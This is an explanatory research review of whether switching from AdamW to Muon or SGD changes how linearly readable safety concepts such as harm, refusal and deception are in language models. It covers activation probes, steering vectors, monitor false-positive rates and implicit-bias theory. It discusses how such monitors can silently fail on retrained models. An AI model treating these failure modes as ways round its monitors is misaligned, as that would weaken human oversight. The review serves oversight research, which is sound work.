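# Does the choice of optimizer change whether safety concepts stay linearly readable?

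## Linear readability, optimizers and why the question arises

A concept is linearly readable in a language model when a linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations can tell, well above chance, whether the concept is present in new examples. Several oversight methods depend on this property. Researchers fit small classifiers that flag harmful or deceptive content while a model processes it, and they add vectors to a model's activations to make it refuse more or less often. Each classifier or vector is made for one model, which was trained with a particular optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights), weight decay and learning-rate schedule. Since 2025, several large developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have replaced the long-standard optimizer AdamW with a newer one, Muon. Researchers have some theoretical predictions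 about how such a change affects the directions in a model's activations, and some measurements from controlled experiments, but most of these experiments concern numbers, tokens, image classes or general language tasks rather than deception, refusal or harm.

### Probes, directions and steering vectors

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector of numbers, its activations. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. In Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2, the vector has 7,168 entries and 61 layers add to it (*Kimi K2* technical report, 2025). Much interpretability research assumes that concepts correspond to directions in activation space rather than to single entries, which usually mean little by themselves.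 A concept direction is one along which a concept's presence or strength varies.

To build a probe for harmful requests, for example, a researcher collects questions such as "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?" and "How do I fix the lock on my own door?", runs each through the model, and records the residual stream vector h at one layer, at the last token of the question. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b from that vector. The researcher trains the weights w and the offset b so that harmful questions score high and harmless ones low, then checks the scores on held-out questions. The questions are paired by topic because if all the harmful ones were about burglary and all the harmless ones about cooking, the probe could succeed by detecting the topic.

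A difference-of-means direction, d, is the average activation over the harmful questions minus the average over the harmless ones, so it needs no training. Researchers often reuse d as a steering vector by replacing h with h + αd during a new run, where α sets the strength. If d captures what the model treats as harm, a positive α should make the model more likely to refuse the question about one's own door, and a negative α should make it less likely to refuse the question about the neighbour's.

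The probe's weights and the difference of means can point in different directions. Suppose the two class averages differ by the same amount on two axes, while the activations within each class have a variance of 1 on the first axis and 9 on the second. The difference of means points along (1, 1). If both classes are Gaussian with these variances, the best linear classifier gives less weight to the noisier axis. Its weights are proportional to (1, 1/9), about 39 degrees away from the difference of means. A training recipe that changed only the scatter within each class would therefore rotate the best probe without changing the difference-of-means direction.

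### Three properties that are easy to confuse

A high probe score on held-out questions shows that harmfulness is linearly readable. Separate evidence is needed to show that harm shifts the activations in the same direction in every context, or that adding this direction changes what the model does, though people often infer both from the probe score alone.

A two-dimensional example shows how a concept can be linearly readable even when its shift is not consistent across contexts. Suppose harmless requests sit at the origin, a harmful request in plain English moves the activations by (2, 0), and a harmful request hidden in computer code moves them by (0, 2). A probe with weights (1, 1) gives every harmful request a score of 2 and every harmless one a score of 0, so it separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly in both contexts. Yet the two difference-of-means directions are perpendicular.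 A probe fitted to the English requests alone would have weights along (1, 0) and would give harmful code the same score as harmless code. The practical check is to measure the angle between the directions computed in each context, and to train a probe in one context and test it in another.

The residual stream can carry a trace of harmfulness that no later layer uses. A probe would find the trace, but steering along it would do nothing, because behaviour depends on the later layers. Conversely, a large enough push in some direction may make a model refuse or produce nonsense, even though no real request ever moves the activations that way. Chat models also refuse most harmful requests, so the average activations for harmful and harmless questions differ both in the harm and in the refusal that is about to follow. A difference of means mixes the two.

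Monitoring and steering depend on different properties. A monitor that reads activations needs the concept to be linearly readable, and it also needs the shift to be consistent if it has to work on kinds of request absent from its training set. Steering needs changes along the concept's direction to affect behaviour. A new optimizer might preserve one of these properties and disturb another, so a good probe score on the new model does not by itself show that an intervention will work.

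### How to score a probe

Researchers usually measure a probe's quality by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, if three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.92.

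A working monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the monitor flags at that threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor in the example catches two of the three harmful requests and wrongly flags one of the four harmless ones, so its false-positive rate is 25%. When harmful requests are rare, even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. If a service receives a million requests a day and one in a thousand is harmful, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 9,990 false alarms a day and at most 1,000 true ones.

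AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss a change in activation length, which is one likely effect of a new training recipe. Suppose an old probe scores harmless requests around 1 and harmful ones around 3, with the threshold at 2. If a new model has the same geometry but activations 2.5 times as long, and the probe has no offset, the scores move to about 2.5 and 7.5. The AUROC does not change, but the monitor now flags nearly every request because harmless ones also score above the threshold.

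### What SGD, AdamW and Muon do to a weight matrix

Most of a transformer's parameters sit in matrices that read from the residual stream and write to it. At each training step the software computes, for each weight matrix W, a gradient G of the same shape, whose entries measure how fast the loss (the model's prediction error) rises as each weight rises. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, write the three optimizers as rules for a single such matrix. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, steps along the negative gradient, with a learning rate η that sets the size of the step:

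W ← W − ηG

Adam keeps two running averages for every entry of the matrix, one of the gradient (M) and one of the squared gradient (S). It corrects both for having started at zero and divides one by the square root of the other, with a tiny constant ε to prevent division by zero. AdamW adds weight decay, of strength λ, apart from the gradient step:

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηM / (√S + ε)

On the first step, this ratio is the sign of each gradient entry, up to ε, and it stays close to the sign wherever the gradient is steady. This is why *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes AdamW as approximately sign descent. Entries with noisy gradients that keep changing sign take smaller steps.

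Muon treats the matrix as a whole. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, M = UΣVᵀ, which splits it into a set of perpendicular input directions, a matching set of output directions, and singular values (the entries of Σ) that measure how strongly the matrix carries each input direction to its output. Muon forms a running average M of the gradient, discards the singular values and keeps the directions:

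W ← W − ηUVᵀ

The gradient matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1) shows how much the three optimizers differ. The sign update stands in for Adam here.

| Rule | Rows of the step, before the learning rate | Singular values | Step applied to the input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (3, 1) and (1, 1) | 3.41 and 0.59 | (2, 0) |
| Sign update (simplified Adam) | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 and 0 | (0, 0) |
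| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | (1, −1) |

SGD keeps the gradient's imbalance, in which one direction is almost six times as strong as the other. The sign update makes the two rows identical, so the step runs along a single direction and the layer's response to the input (1, −1) does not change. Muon's step is equally large in both directions. This example shows how an optimizer might influence concept directions. A rare concept contributes a weak component to the gradient, and Muon amplifies weak components relative to strong ones.

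The example exaggerates the contrast. If the top right entry is changed from 1 to −1, the sign update has two equal singular values of 1.41, as balanced as Muon's. Whether Adam evens out a gradient's singular values or collapses the gradient depends on the signs of its entries, and so on the axes in which the weights are written. Rotating those axes rotates the SGD and Muon steps too, but generally not Adam's.

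An exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, called the Newton–Schulz iteration. It first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1. Each round then changes every singular value s to as + bs³ + cs⁵ and leaves the directions unchanged. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses eight rounds with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, which pull the values together quickly, then two with a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, which settle them at 1 (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). On the matrix above, the scaled singular values start at 0.99 and 0.17, and one round with the first set of coefficients brings them to 0.71 and 0.56.

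Each of these update rules can be described as taking the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given step size, but they measure size differently. The sign update limits the largest single entry. Muon limits the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. Since a layer computes Wx from its input x, this limits how far one step can move the layer's output for an input of given length. In the theory of maximum-margin solutions, the choice of norm also determines which separating direction training approaches.

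### Weight decay and the learning-rate schedule

Weight decay shrinks the weights by a small fraction at every step, so any component the gradient stops reinforcing fades. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two models in its report, DeepSeek set the weight decay coefficient λ to 0.1 and held the learning rate at 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for most of the run. At that rate, each step shrinks the weights by 0.0027%, and a component that is no longer reinforced halves in about 26,000 steps. The full run took more than 420,000 steps, given 32 trillion training tokens in batches of at most 75.5 million.

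The schedule sets how η changes over the run. DeepSeek raised it linearly for 2,000 steps, held it, and near the end lowered it to a tenth of the peak along a cosine curve. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) uses the standard warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which η rises linearly, stays at a plateau until 80% of the steps are done, and then falls linearly to zero. According to *GLM-4.5* (2025), Zhipu AI's early experiments with a long plateau gave worse results on the benchmarks SimpleQA and MMLU, so the team trained its GLM-4.5 model with a cosine decay from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

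An experiment that changes the learning-rate schedule usually changes the weight decay too, because the decay factor contains the learning rate η. If the schedule lowers η to a tenth of its value, the decay per step also falls to a tenth. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposes a variant in which decay falls with the square of the learning rate, so in the same case it would fall to a hundredth.

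### Who has moved to Muon

AdamW, introduced in 2017, became the standard optimizer for training language models. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) released a newer optimizer of the same name for the hidden layers of neural networks. They claimed over 30% better sample efficiency for less than 3% extra running time. Within two years, developers had used Muon to train some of the largest open-weight models.

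Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens with a version of Muon it named MuonClip. It chose Muon because, according to *Kimi K2*, Muon substantially outperforms AdamW at equal compute and model size. Zhipu used Muon for GLM-4.5 and kept it for the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 (*GLM-5*, 2026). DeepSeek used Muon for most modules of both DeepSeek-V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, citing faster convergence and better stability. In July 2026, Kimi announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, trained with a variant called Per-Head Muon.

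Switching has also become easy. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, includes Muon with an option that matches the typical size of its steps to AdamW's, so developers can keep their old learning rate and weight decay. Muon's raw step for an m × n matrix has entries with a root-mean-square size of 1/√max(m, n). Multiplying by 0.2√max(m, n) brings this to 0.2, the target for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, while DeepSeek chose 0.18. However, *Negligible in Size* found that on two small models the best peak learning rate was higher for Muon than for AdamW even with this rescaling, so a comparison at equal learning rates may put one optimizer at a disadvantage.

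Few developers apply Muon to every parameter. DeepSeek kept AdamW for the embedding (the table that gives each token its first vector), the prediction head that turns the last vector into the next token, the normalization weights and a few small biases and gates. *MeqMuon* (2026) describes the same division as Muon's normal use, and *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* recommends it. GLM-4.5 is a partial exception because its list of parameters exempt from Muon includes embeddings, biases and normalization weights but not the output head. Switching to Muon therefore usually changes the optimizer for the layers between the embedding and the prediction head, while AdamW still trains the matrices that start the residual stream and read it out. Early layers might change least as a result, although the embeddings adapt during training to the layers above them. This reasoning does not draw on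 results from any safety probe.

"Muon" also refers to several procedures, so knowing that a developer "switched to Muon" isn't enough to tell which update the attention heads received. GLM-4.5's recipe orthogonalized the projection matrices of all attention heads together. With that recipe, a memory-saving form of attention scored lower on benchmarks than a more conventional one. For GLM-5, the team split the matrices and orthogonalized each head's part separately, which closed the gap.

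Outsiders know far less about how closed models are trained. OpenAI stated in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report that it would give no details of the training method, and leading closed labs' system cards deal mainly with capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. Users generally cannot tell whether a new version was trained with a different optimizer. They also cannot run probes, which require access to the activations, so developers have to re-test closed models themselves.

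The optimizer can alter a model's internal quantities. When Moonshot trained a 53-billion-parameter model with unmodified Muon, its attention logits, the raw scores that determine how much one token draws on another, quickly passed 1,000. The team had met this problem less often with AdamW. To limit it, MuonClip shrinks the query and key weights of any head whose logits exceed a cap, which was 100 for Kimi K2. DeepSeek instead normalizes the queries and keys, and GLM-5's logits stayed stable with the per-head split alone. These remedies are part of why released models are poor evidence about the effects of optimizers. A Muon model tends to differ from its AdamW predecessor in attention design and data as well.

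Controlled pairs of models are more informative. Ruan and colleagues trained models with the same architecture, data and budget but different optimizers. They report that the Muon models separate classes by wider margins and have a higher effective rank, meaning that more directions carry a substantial share of the activations' variance. They measured this on image classification and ordinary web text, so any such advantage for harmful requests is an inference.

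## What theory predicts when the optimizer changes

Theory predicts that changing the optimizer will usually leave a concept linearly readable but may change its direction. This prediction draws on two explanations of why language models have concept directions. One is that the directions result from next-token prediction, aided by a property of gradient descent, and the other is that they result from which words tend to appear near each other in text. Researchers have tested these explanations on concepts such as gender, language, months and places, but not on harm, refusal or deception, so extending the prediction to those concepts is an inference.

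### A simple model of concepts and tokens

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, treat language as a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts. Each combination of values has its own token; "king" and "queen", for example, differ only in gender. A context determines some of the concepts, and the model has to predict the rest from those. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender.

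The language model gives each context x a vector f(x) and each token y a vector g(y), and computes probabilities from their inner products:

p̂(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summed over all tokens y′

In a transformer, f(x) corresponds to the residual stream after the last layer and g(y) to the token's row in the prediction head. Jiang and colleagues call these vectors embeddings and unembeddings, but "embeddings" usually refers to the input table, so "context vectors" and "token vectors" are clearer here. Their model leaves out the middle layers, which probes often read.

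Jiang and colleagues call a concept linear if changing only that concept always shifts a token's vector in the same direction. For gender, g(king) − g(queen) must be parallel to g(man) − g(woman). They define linearity the same way for context vectors. This definition is stricter than linear readability and closer to the consistent shift that a monitor needs on unfamiliar kinds of request.

### Linearity from correct probabilities

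One route to linearity does not involve the optimizer. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens in the same context cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves

ln [p̂(king | x) / p̂(queen | x)] = f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen))

Suppose that in every context that doesn't specify gender, the model gives the same log-odds for king against queen as for man against woman. Then the vector difference between king and queen has the same inner product with each of those context vectors as the difference between man and woman. The two differences therefore have the same projection onto the space that the context vectors span, so they are parallel within that space. The derivation uses only the model's probabilities, so it holds whether the model was trained with SGD, AdamW or Muon.

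The assumption is strong because it covers even pairs that the context rules out, such as man and woman after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", where both true probabilities are zero and the data do not determine their ratio. It also fits only concepts that are independent of one another. If a concept depends directly on k others, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the projected differences lie in a space of at most 2ᵏ dimensions, so a concept of harm that depended on three others could spread over up to eight. They note that in an earlier experiment, truthfulness occupied several dimensions in a language model, though that experiment did not compare optimizers.

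Correct probabilities also don't determine much of the geometry. If we multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the inverse of A's transpose, all inner products and predictions stay the same. Parallel differences stay parallel, and refitting a linear probe's weights can compensate for the change, so a concept remains exactly as readable. But lengths and the angles between concept directions can change. Two optimizers could therefore produce models with identical predictions and equally good refitted probes, even though a probe trained on one model fails on the other.

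### Linearity from gradient descent

In simulations, Jiang and colleagues found linear concepts even when they generated the dependencies between concepts at random, which the log-odds argument does not explain. Their other derivation uses contexts that determine the concept's value. For example, after a context that establishes gender as male, "queen" should have a probability of zero. A softmax can only approach zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the scores of "king" and "queen".

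Let v be the difference g(king) − g(queen), and let f₁ and f₀ be the vectors of a context that settles gender as male and one that settles it as female. This part of the training problem has the loss

L(v) = exp(−v·f₁) + exp(v·f₀)

v is a linear classifier with two training points, f₁ and −f₀, and the loss falls towards zero if v has a positive inner product with both. The loss never reaches zero at any finite length of v, so v keeps growing and only its direction settles. In 2018, Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on such a loss converges in direction to the l2 maximum-margin solution, which is the shortest vector, in Euclidean length, that gives every point a score of at least 1.

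That solution is unique, and the pair man and woman has the same two training points as the pair king and queen. The two token differences therefore approach the same direction, as long as the context vectors stay fixed and some vector separates the two points.

In practice both kinds of vector train together. Jiang and colleagues begin with a single pair of vectors u and v and the loss L = exp(−u·v). Each step of gradient descent adds a little of one vector to the other:

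u ← u + ηLv and v ← v + ηLu

The sum u + v grows by a factor of 1 + ηL at each step, while the difference u − v shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηL. Both vectors therefore turn towards their sum, and the angle between them goes to zero. The paper extends this to many token pairs and proves that all the token differences, and the context difference f₁ − f₀, converge to one direction. The proof requires the initial vectors to be orthogonal and equally long, which is roughly true of random vectors in high dimensions.

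This alignment matters for steering. Adding αd to a context vector changes the log-odds of king against queen by αd·v, so a steering vector of a given length has the most effect when it points along the token difference. In LLaMA-2, the alignment was much weaker than in the theory. Using pairs of sentences that differ in one or two words, Jiang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.042 between matching context and token differences, compared with 0.011 for mismatched ones.

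### How the optimizer changes the limiting direction

The second derivation depends on the l2 norm, and other optimizers approach maximum-margin solutions for other norms. For example, with a single training point at (2, 1), the classifier v must satisfy 2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1. The shortest such vector in the l2 norm is (0.4, 0.2), which points along (2, 1). The l∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, so the smaller entry can grow to match the larger one without increasing the norm. The smallest solution in that norm is (1/3, 1/3), which points along (1, 1). Both directions classify the point correctly, but they are 18 degrees apart.

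The angle between the two directions can be larger in high dimensions. For a single point with thousands of entries drawn from a Gaussian distribution, it is about 37 degrees.

The table gives the limit for several update rules. Muon acts on matrices, so its training point is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, and the last column gives the diagonal of the solution. The Frobenius norm is the l2 norm of a matrix's entries.

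| Update rule | Norm that defines the limiting margin | Direction in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | l2 | (2, 1) |
| Full-batch Adam, ε = 0 | l∞ | (1, 1) |
| Full-batch Adam, ε > 0 | l2, after very long training | (2, 1) |
| Muon, exact | Spectral | (1, 1) |
| Muon, five Newton–Schulz rounds, ε = 0 | Neither spectral nor Frobenius | (0.62, 1) |
| Muon, five Newton–Schulz rounds, ε > 0 | Frobenius, after very long training | (2, 1) |

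The l∞ result for Adam comes from Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*. They analysed Adam with the whole training set used at every step and no constant ε in the divisor. If ε is included, Adam behaves like gradient descent once the gradients become small relative to ε. In experiments on synthetic data with five classes, Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, found that Adam first moved towards the l∞ solution, then began to drift towards the l2 solution after about 10,000 steps. The drift started earlier when ε was larger. They consider the l∞ phase more relevant in practice because ε is typically around 10⁻⁸ and training usually ends before the gradients are that small.

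Batch size also affects which solution Adam reaches. In *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), Baek, Song and Yun studied Adam with one example per step. Its running average of squared gradients then mixes gradients from different examples, so the step no longer reduces to a sign. If the entries within each example have equal absolute value, as in (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, −2), Adam divides every entry of the gradient by nearly the same number, which amounts to rescaling the gradient. Baek and colleagues prove that Adam then reaches the l2 solution. On other data, the norm that characterizes the solution depends on the dataset. With ten Gaussian points in 50 dimensions, single-example Adam ended closer to the l2 solution than to the l∞ one. Language models train on batches that are large but still a tiny part of the data, which falls between single-example and full-batch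 training, so it is too simple to assume that Adam reaches the l∞ solution.

Fan and colleagues proved that an idealized version of Muon without momentum approaches the spectral-norm margin when it trains a linear classifier's whole weight matrix. A later version of their paper, *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, covers Muon itself. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the results for Adam and Muon to some deep networks. They also covered training where Muon updates some parameters and Adam the rest, which is how most developers use Muon, and found that the margin then depends on a hybrid of the two norms. Their theorems apply to networks where multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor, which is generally not true of transformers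 with residual connections. The theorems also assume that the direction of the weights converges, and guarantee only a point that satisfies the local conditions for a maximum margin, so the margin may not be the largest possible.

*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, October 2026) showed that Muon as people run it loses the spectral bias. Muon divides the gradient by its norm plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁷, and then applies a fixed number of Newton–Schulz rounds. When the gradient's norm is far smaller than ε, the division leaves a tiny matrix, on which the rounds act almost like multiplication by a constant. Muon's step becomes proportional to the gradient, and its direction converges to gradient descent's Frobenius solution.

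Five rounds with the usual coefficients multiply a very small singular value by 3.4445⁵, or about 485, so the steps become proportional to the gradient only once its norm is well below 10⁻⁷/485, or roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Wu and colleagues studied perfectly separable data, where the loss goes to zero and gradients can become that small. A language model's loss stays well above zero because the next token is rarely certain, so this result probably has little bearing on ordinary pretraining.

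The Newton–Schulz approximation matters sooner than the constant ε does. With ε = 0, five rounds on the example matrix leave the originally larger singular value at about 0.62 times the smaller one, reversing their order. DeepSeek's ten-round version brings the ratio within 0.1% of 1. Wu and colleagues recover the spectral solution with a different Newton–Schulz polynomial by increasing the number of rounds with the logarithm of the training step. Their formula gives 57 rounds at step 100,000, far more than people use in practice.

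All these limits describe endless training without weight decay on data that a classifier can separate perfectly. Gradient descent also approaches its limit very slowly, with an error that shrinks like 1/log t after t steps. So the theorems are a better guide to the direction in which each optimizer biases training than to where a language model ends up.

These results apply more directly to the probe. A few hundred prompts are almost always separable in a space of several thousand dimensions, so a probe trained without regularization also moves towards a maximum-margin solution. Training one probe with gradient descent and another with Adam could therefore yield different directions even on the same language model. A comparison between two language models should use the same probe-training procedure for both.

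### Which parts of the argument survive

Together, these results and Jiang and colleagues' proofs suggest which conclusions depend on gradient descent. This is an inference from the theorems, since none of the papers proves linearity for Adam or Muon.

With fixed context vectors, token differences seem to end up parallel as long as the training points determine a unique limit. The king–queen and man–woman pairs have the same training points, so if Adam moves one difference towards (1, 1), it moves the other there too. But the l∞ solution is not always unique. For example, the context vectors f₁ = (2, 1, 1) and f₀ = (−2, 1, 1) give the training points (2, 1, 1) and (2, −1, −1). Any vector (1, a, −a) with a between −1 and 1 gives both points a score of 2, which is the highest score both can reach when no entry exceeds 1. Zhang and colleagues' theorem shows that Adam reaches the best margin,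 but not which of these directions it takes. The differences for separate token pairs might still end up parallel, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

Muon adds another complication because its step for one token depends on the gradients of all the others. In this one-concept problem, however, gradient descent's parallel solution is also a spectral maximum-margin solution. To see why, suppose the differences for K token pairs are the rows of a matrix. Every row must satisfy the same two constraints, so the average row satisfies them too and is at least as long as the l2 solution. The matrix's spectral norm is at least √K times the length of the average row, and therefore at least √K times the length of the l2 solution. A matrix whose rows all equal the l2 solution reaches this minimum. The solution is again not unique, because other matrices can have the same spectral norm but vary in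 directions that don't change the required scores.

When a gradient step changes several concepts at once, Muon preserves parallel differences better than Adam does. Suppose the step adds (1, 1) to a token if it is royal, (1, 1) if it is plural and (1, 3) if it is male, and subtracts the same amount for each property the token lacks. The sign update again stands in for Adam.

| Token | SGD step | Sign step |
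|---|---|---|
| kings | (3, 5) | (1, 1) |
| queens | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| king | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| queen | (−1, −3) | (−1, −1) |

Under SGD, the male token's step minus the female token's step is (2, 6) for both the plural pair (kings and queens) and the singular pair (king and queen). Under the sign update, the difference is (0, 2) for the plural pair and (2, 2) for the singular pair, so the two directions are 45 degrees apart. The sign update takes the sign of each entry separately, so one concept's contribution can determine whether another's affects the result.

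Muon's step equals the gradient matrix G times (GᵀG)^(−1/2), so it multiplies every token's row by the same matrix, and equal differences between rows stay equal. If the vocabulary also contains the four non-royal counterparts, Muon moves gender along (−0.09, 1.00) for every pair. Newton–Schulz approximations also preserve equal differences, because they too multiply every row by one matrix. Released Muon models may not gain much from this, since developers usually train the prediction head, which contains the token vectors, with AdamW.

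The published proof that token and context vectors align depends more heavily on gradient descent, but part of the result still holds with sign updates. In the two-vector problem, a sign update adds η times the signs of v to u, and η times the signs of u to v. Matching entries with the same sign grow together. Entries with different signs move towards zero until the one smaller in magnitude crosses it, after which they also grow together. Barring exact ties, both vectors end up along the signs of u + v, so they still align, but in a different direction than under gradient descent. The proof for many token pairs does not carry over, because it starts from equal lengths and right angles, which taking signs does not preserve.

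Orthogonality also depends only partly on the optimizer. Jiang and colleagues prove that if two concepts are unrelated, learning the value of one moves the context vector at right angles to the other's token difference. For example, if learning that a person is royal does not change the odds of male against female, the resulting shift in f(x) must have zero inner product with g(king) − g(queen). This result requires only correct probabilities, so it holds for any optimizer that achieves them. For two token directions to be at right angles, token and context directions must also match, and the argument for that match relies on gradient descent.

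In this theoretical model, adding a difference-of-means direction as a steering vector leaves the log-odds of unrelated concepts unchanged whichever optimizer trained the network, provided the probabilities are correct and the concepts are linear. The angles between token directions could change without causing side effects. In a real model, harm and refusal are closely related, so the result doesn't guarantee that one can steer either without affecting the other.

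### Simulations with SGD and Adam

Jiang and colleagues tested their model with artificial data. They generated random dependencies among three to seven concepts, hid some of the values, and trained tables of context and token vectors to predict the complete combinations of values. They measured the average cosine similarity between vector differences for the same concept, where 1 means the differences are parallel.

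| Concepts | Token vectors, SGD | Token vectors, Adam | Context vectors, SGD | Context vectors, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.910 | 0.982 | 0.923 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.959 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.970 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| 7 | 0.995 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.918 |

Both optimizers produced nearly parallel differences, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the result is robust to the choice of optimizer. But Adam scored lower in every comparison. The gap was small for four to six concepts and clearer for three and seven. The seven-concept figures come from only ten runs per optimizer, with a standard error of 0.012 for Adam's token vectors. The direction of the gap fits the kings-and-queens example, but Adam may simply have trained less far, since the runs used different learning rates (0.1 for SGD and 0.001 for Adam) and the similarities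 rise as the loss falls.

Gaps in the data had a larger effect than the optimizer. When Jiang and colleagues removed some combinations of concepts, as in a real vocabulary where many combinations have no word, the context vectors' similarity fell to 0.777 with ten concepts and 0.551 with twelve. The token vectors' similarity stayed higher, at 0.951 and 0.896. Too little training may explain part of the drop, since the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. The context vectors' lower similarity is the more worrying result for oversight, because monitors read those vectors. Jiang and colleagues did not train any of these models with Muon.

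### Geometry from the statistics of language

The other explanation gives the optimizer a smaller role. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) start from word-embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from how often words appear near each other. For each pair of words, the researchers compute roughly the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. The models learn vectors whose inner products match these values as closely as the available dimensions allow.

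Inner products determine lengths and angles, so the data fix the arrangement of words except for a rotation or reflection. If two optimizers both reach the best solution, their arrangements can differ only in this way. A refitted probe would then work equally well on either model, while a probe trained on one would generally point in the wrong direction on the other. Jiang and colleagues' model allows more variation, because its separate context and token vectors let the space stretch as well as turn.

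Patterns in text can give word vectors a particular shape. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them, whatever the season. They proved that this symmetry makes each principal component of the months' vectors a sine or cosine wave over the year. The two strongest components place the months on a circle, and components with faster waves add smaller ripples. Historical years do not wrap around, so their waves form a curved line, from which a linear probe can recover the date. Adding components with faster waves makes the estimate more precise. They found the predicted shapes in both word embeddings and large language models.

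The shapes also persist when some of the text is removed. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together, the months still formed a circle at moderate embedding dimensions. Their explanation is that the time of year also affects how often many other words occur, and the months' links to those words are enough to place them on the circle. Geometry supported by links to so many words should also be hard for an optimizer to disturb, although they did not compare optimizers.

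Most safety concepts look more like a yes-or-no property than a circle. For such properties, Karkada and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Korchinski and colleagues that word vectors form parallelograms when weakly correlated discrete properties drive which words appear together. This pattern underlies analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman." Harmful topics may fit this result quite well, since violence, weapons and fraud each have a large vocabulary.

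This account fits deception less well. "The door is locked" is honest or deceptive depending on whether the door is locked and whether the speaker knows it, and counts of nearby words do not capture that. A model might still learn a direction for deception from longer-range patterns, but this account gives less reason to expect the direction to persist when the optimizer changes. The readability of weakly supported concepts could also depend more on when training stops. Because Muon amplifies weak components of the gradient, a rare concept might become readable earlier under Muon than under gradient descent.

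## Probe accuracy in models trained with AdamW, Muon and SGD

In the main controlled comparisons, concepts stay linearly readable in networks trained with AdamW, Muon and SGD, but probe accuracy varies. Muon usually gives the highest accuracy, by a margin ranging from a fraction of a percentage point to about 12 points, though AdamW does better in one architecture. These comparisons concern the last digits of numbers, the classes of images and the next token in ordinary text. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have made the same comparison for truth, deception, harmfulness or refusal.

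### Reading the last digit of a number

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained language models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, varying the optimizer and the architecture. They tested whether a linear probe could predict a number's last digit from its embedding. Their tokenizer gives every whole number from 0 to 999 its own token, so the model receives 347 without a separate 7. A probe can predict the last digit from the embedding only if training has put that information there.

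The team scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far accuracy exceeds chance. With T equally common classes,

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Kappa is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect classification. With ten digits, an accuracy of 55% gives a kappa of 50%, because it is halfway between chance (10%) and perfect accuracy. Each score is an average over three random seeds, with ten splits of the numbers into training and test sets per seed.

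The table shows kappa for the last digit, with the equivalent accuracy in brackets. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent networks, which summarize the preceding text in a fixed-size state instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones.

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 (86.9%) | 72.1 (74.9%) |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 (80.0%) | 69.7 (72.7%) |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 (79.0%) | 80.1 (82.1%) |

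In the Transformer, Muon lowers the probe's error rate from 25% to 13%. In Mamba-2, Muon has the higher error rate, and Fu and colleagues conclude that neither optimizer has a general advantage. Each optimizer used the same learning rate for all three architectures, and that rate may have suited some architectures better than others.

The training data mattered more than the optimizer. When the team replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other documents, the Muon-trained Transformer's kappa fell from 85.4 to 28.8. When they drew every number at random according to its overall frequency, kappa fell to chance level.

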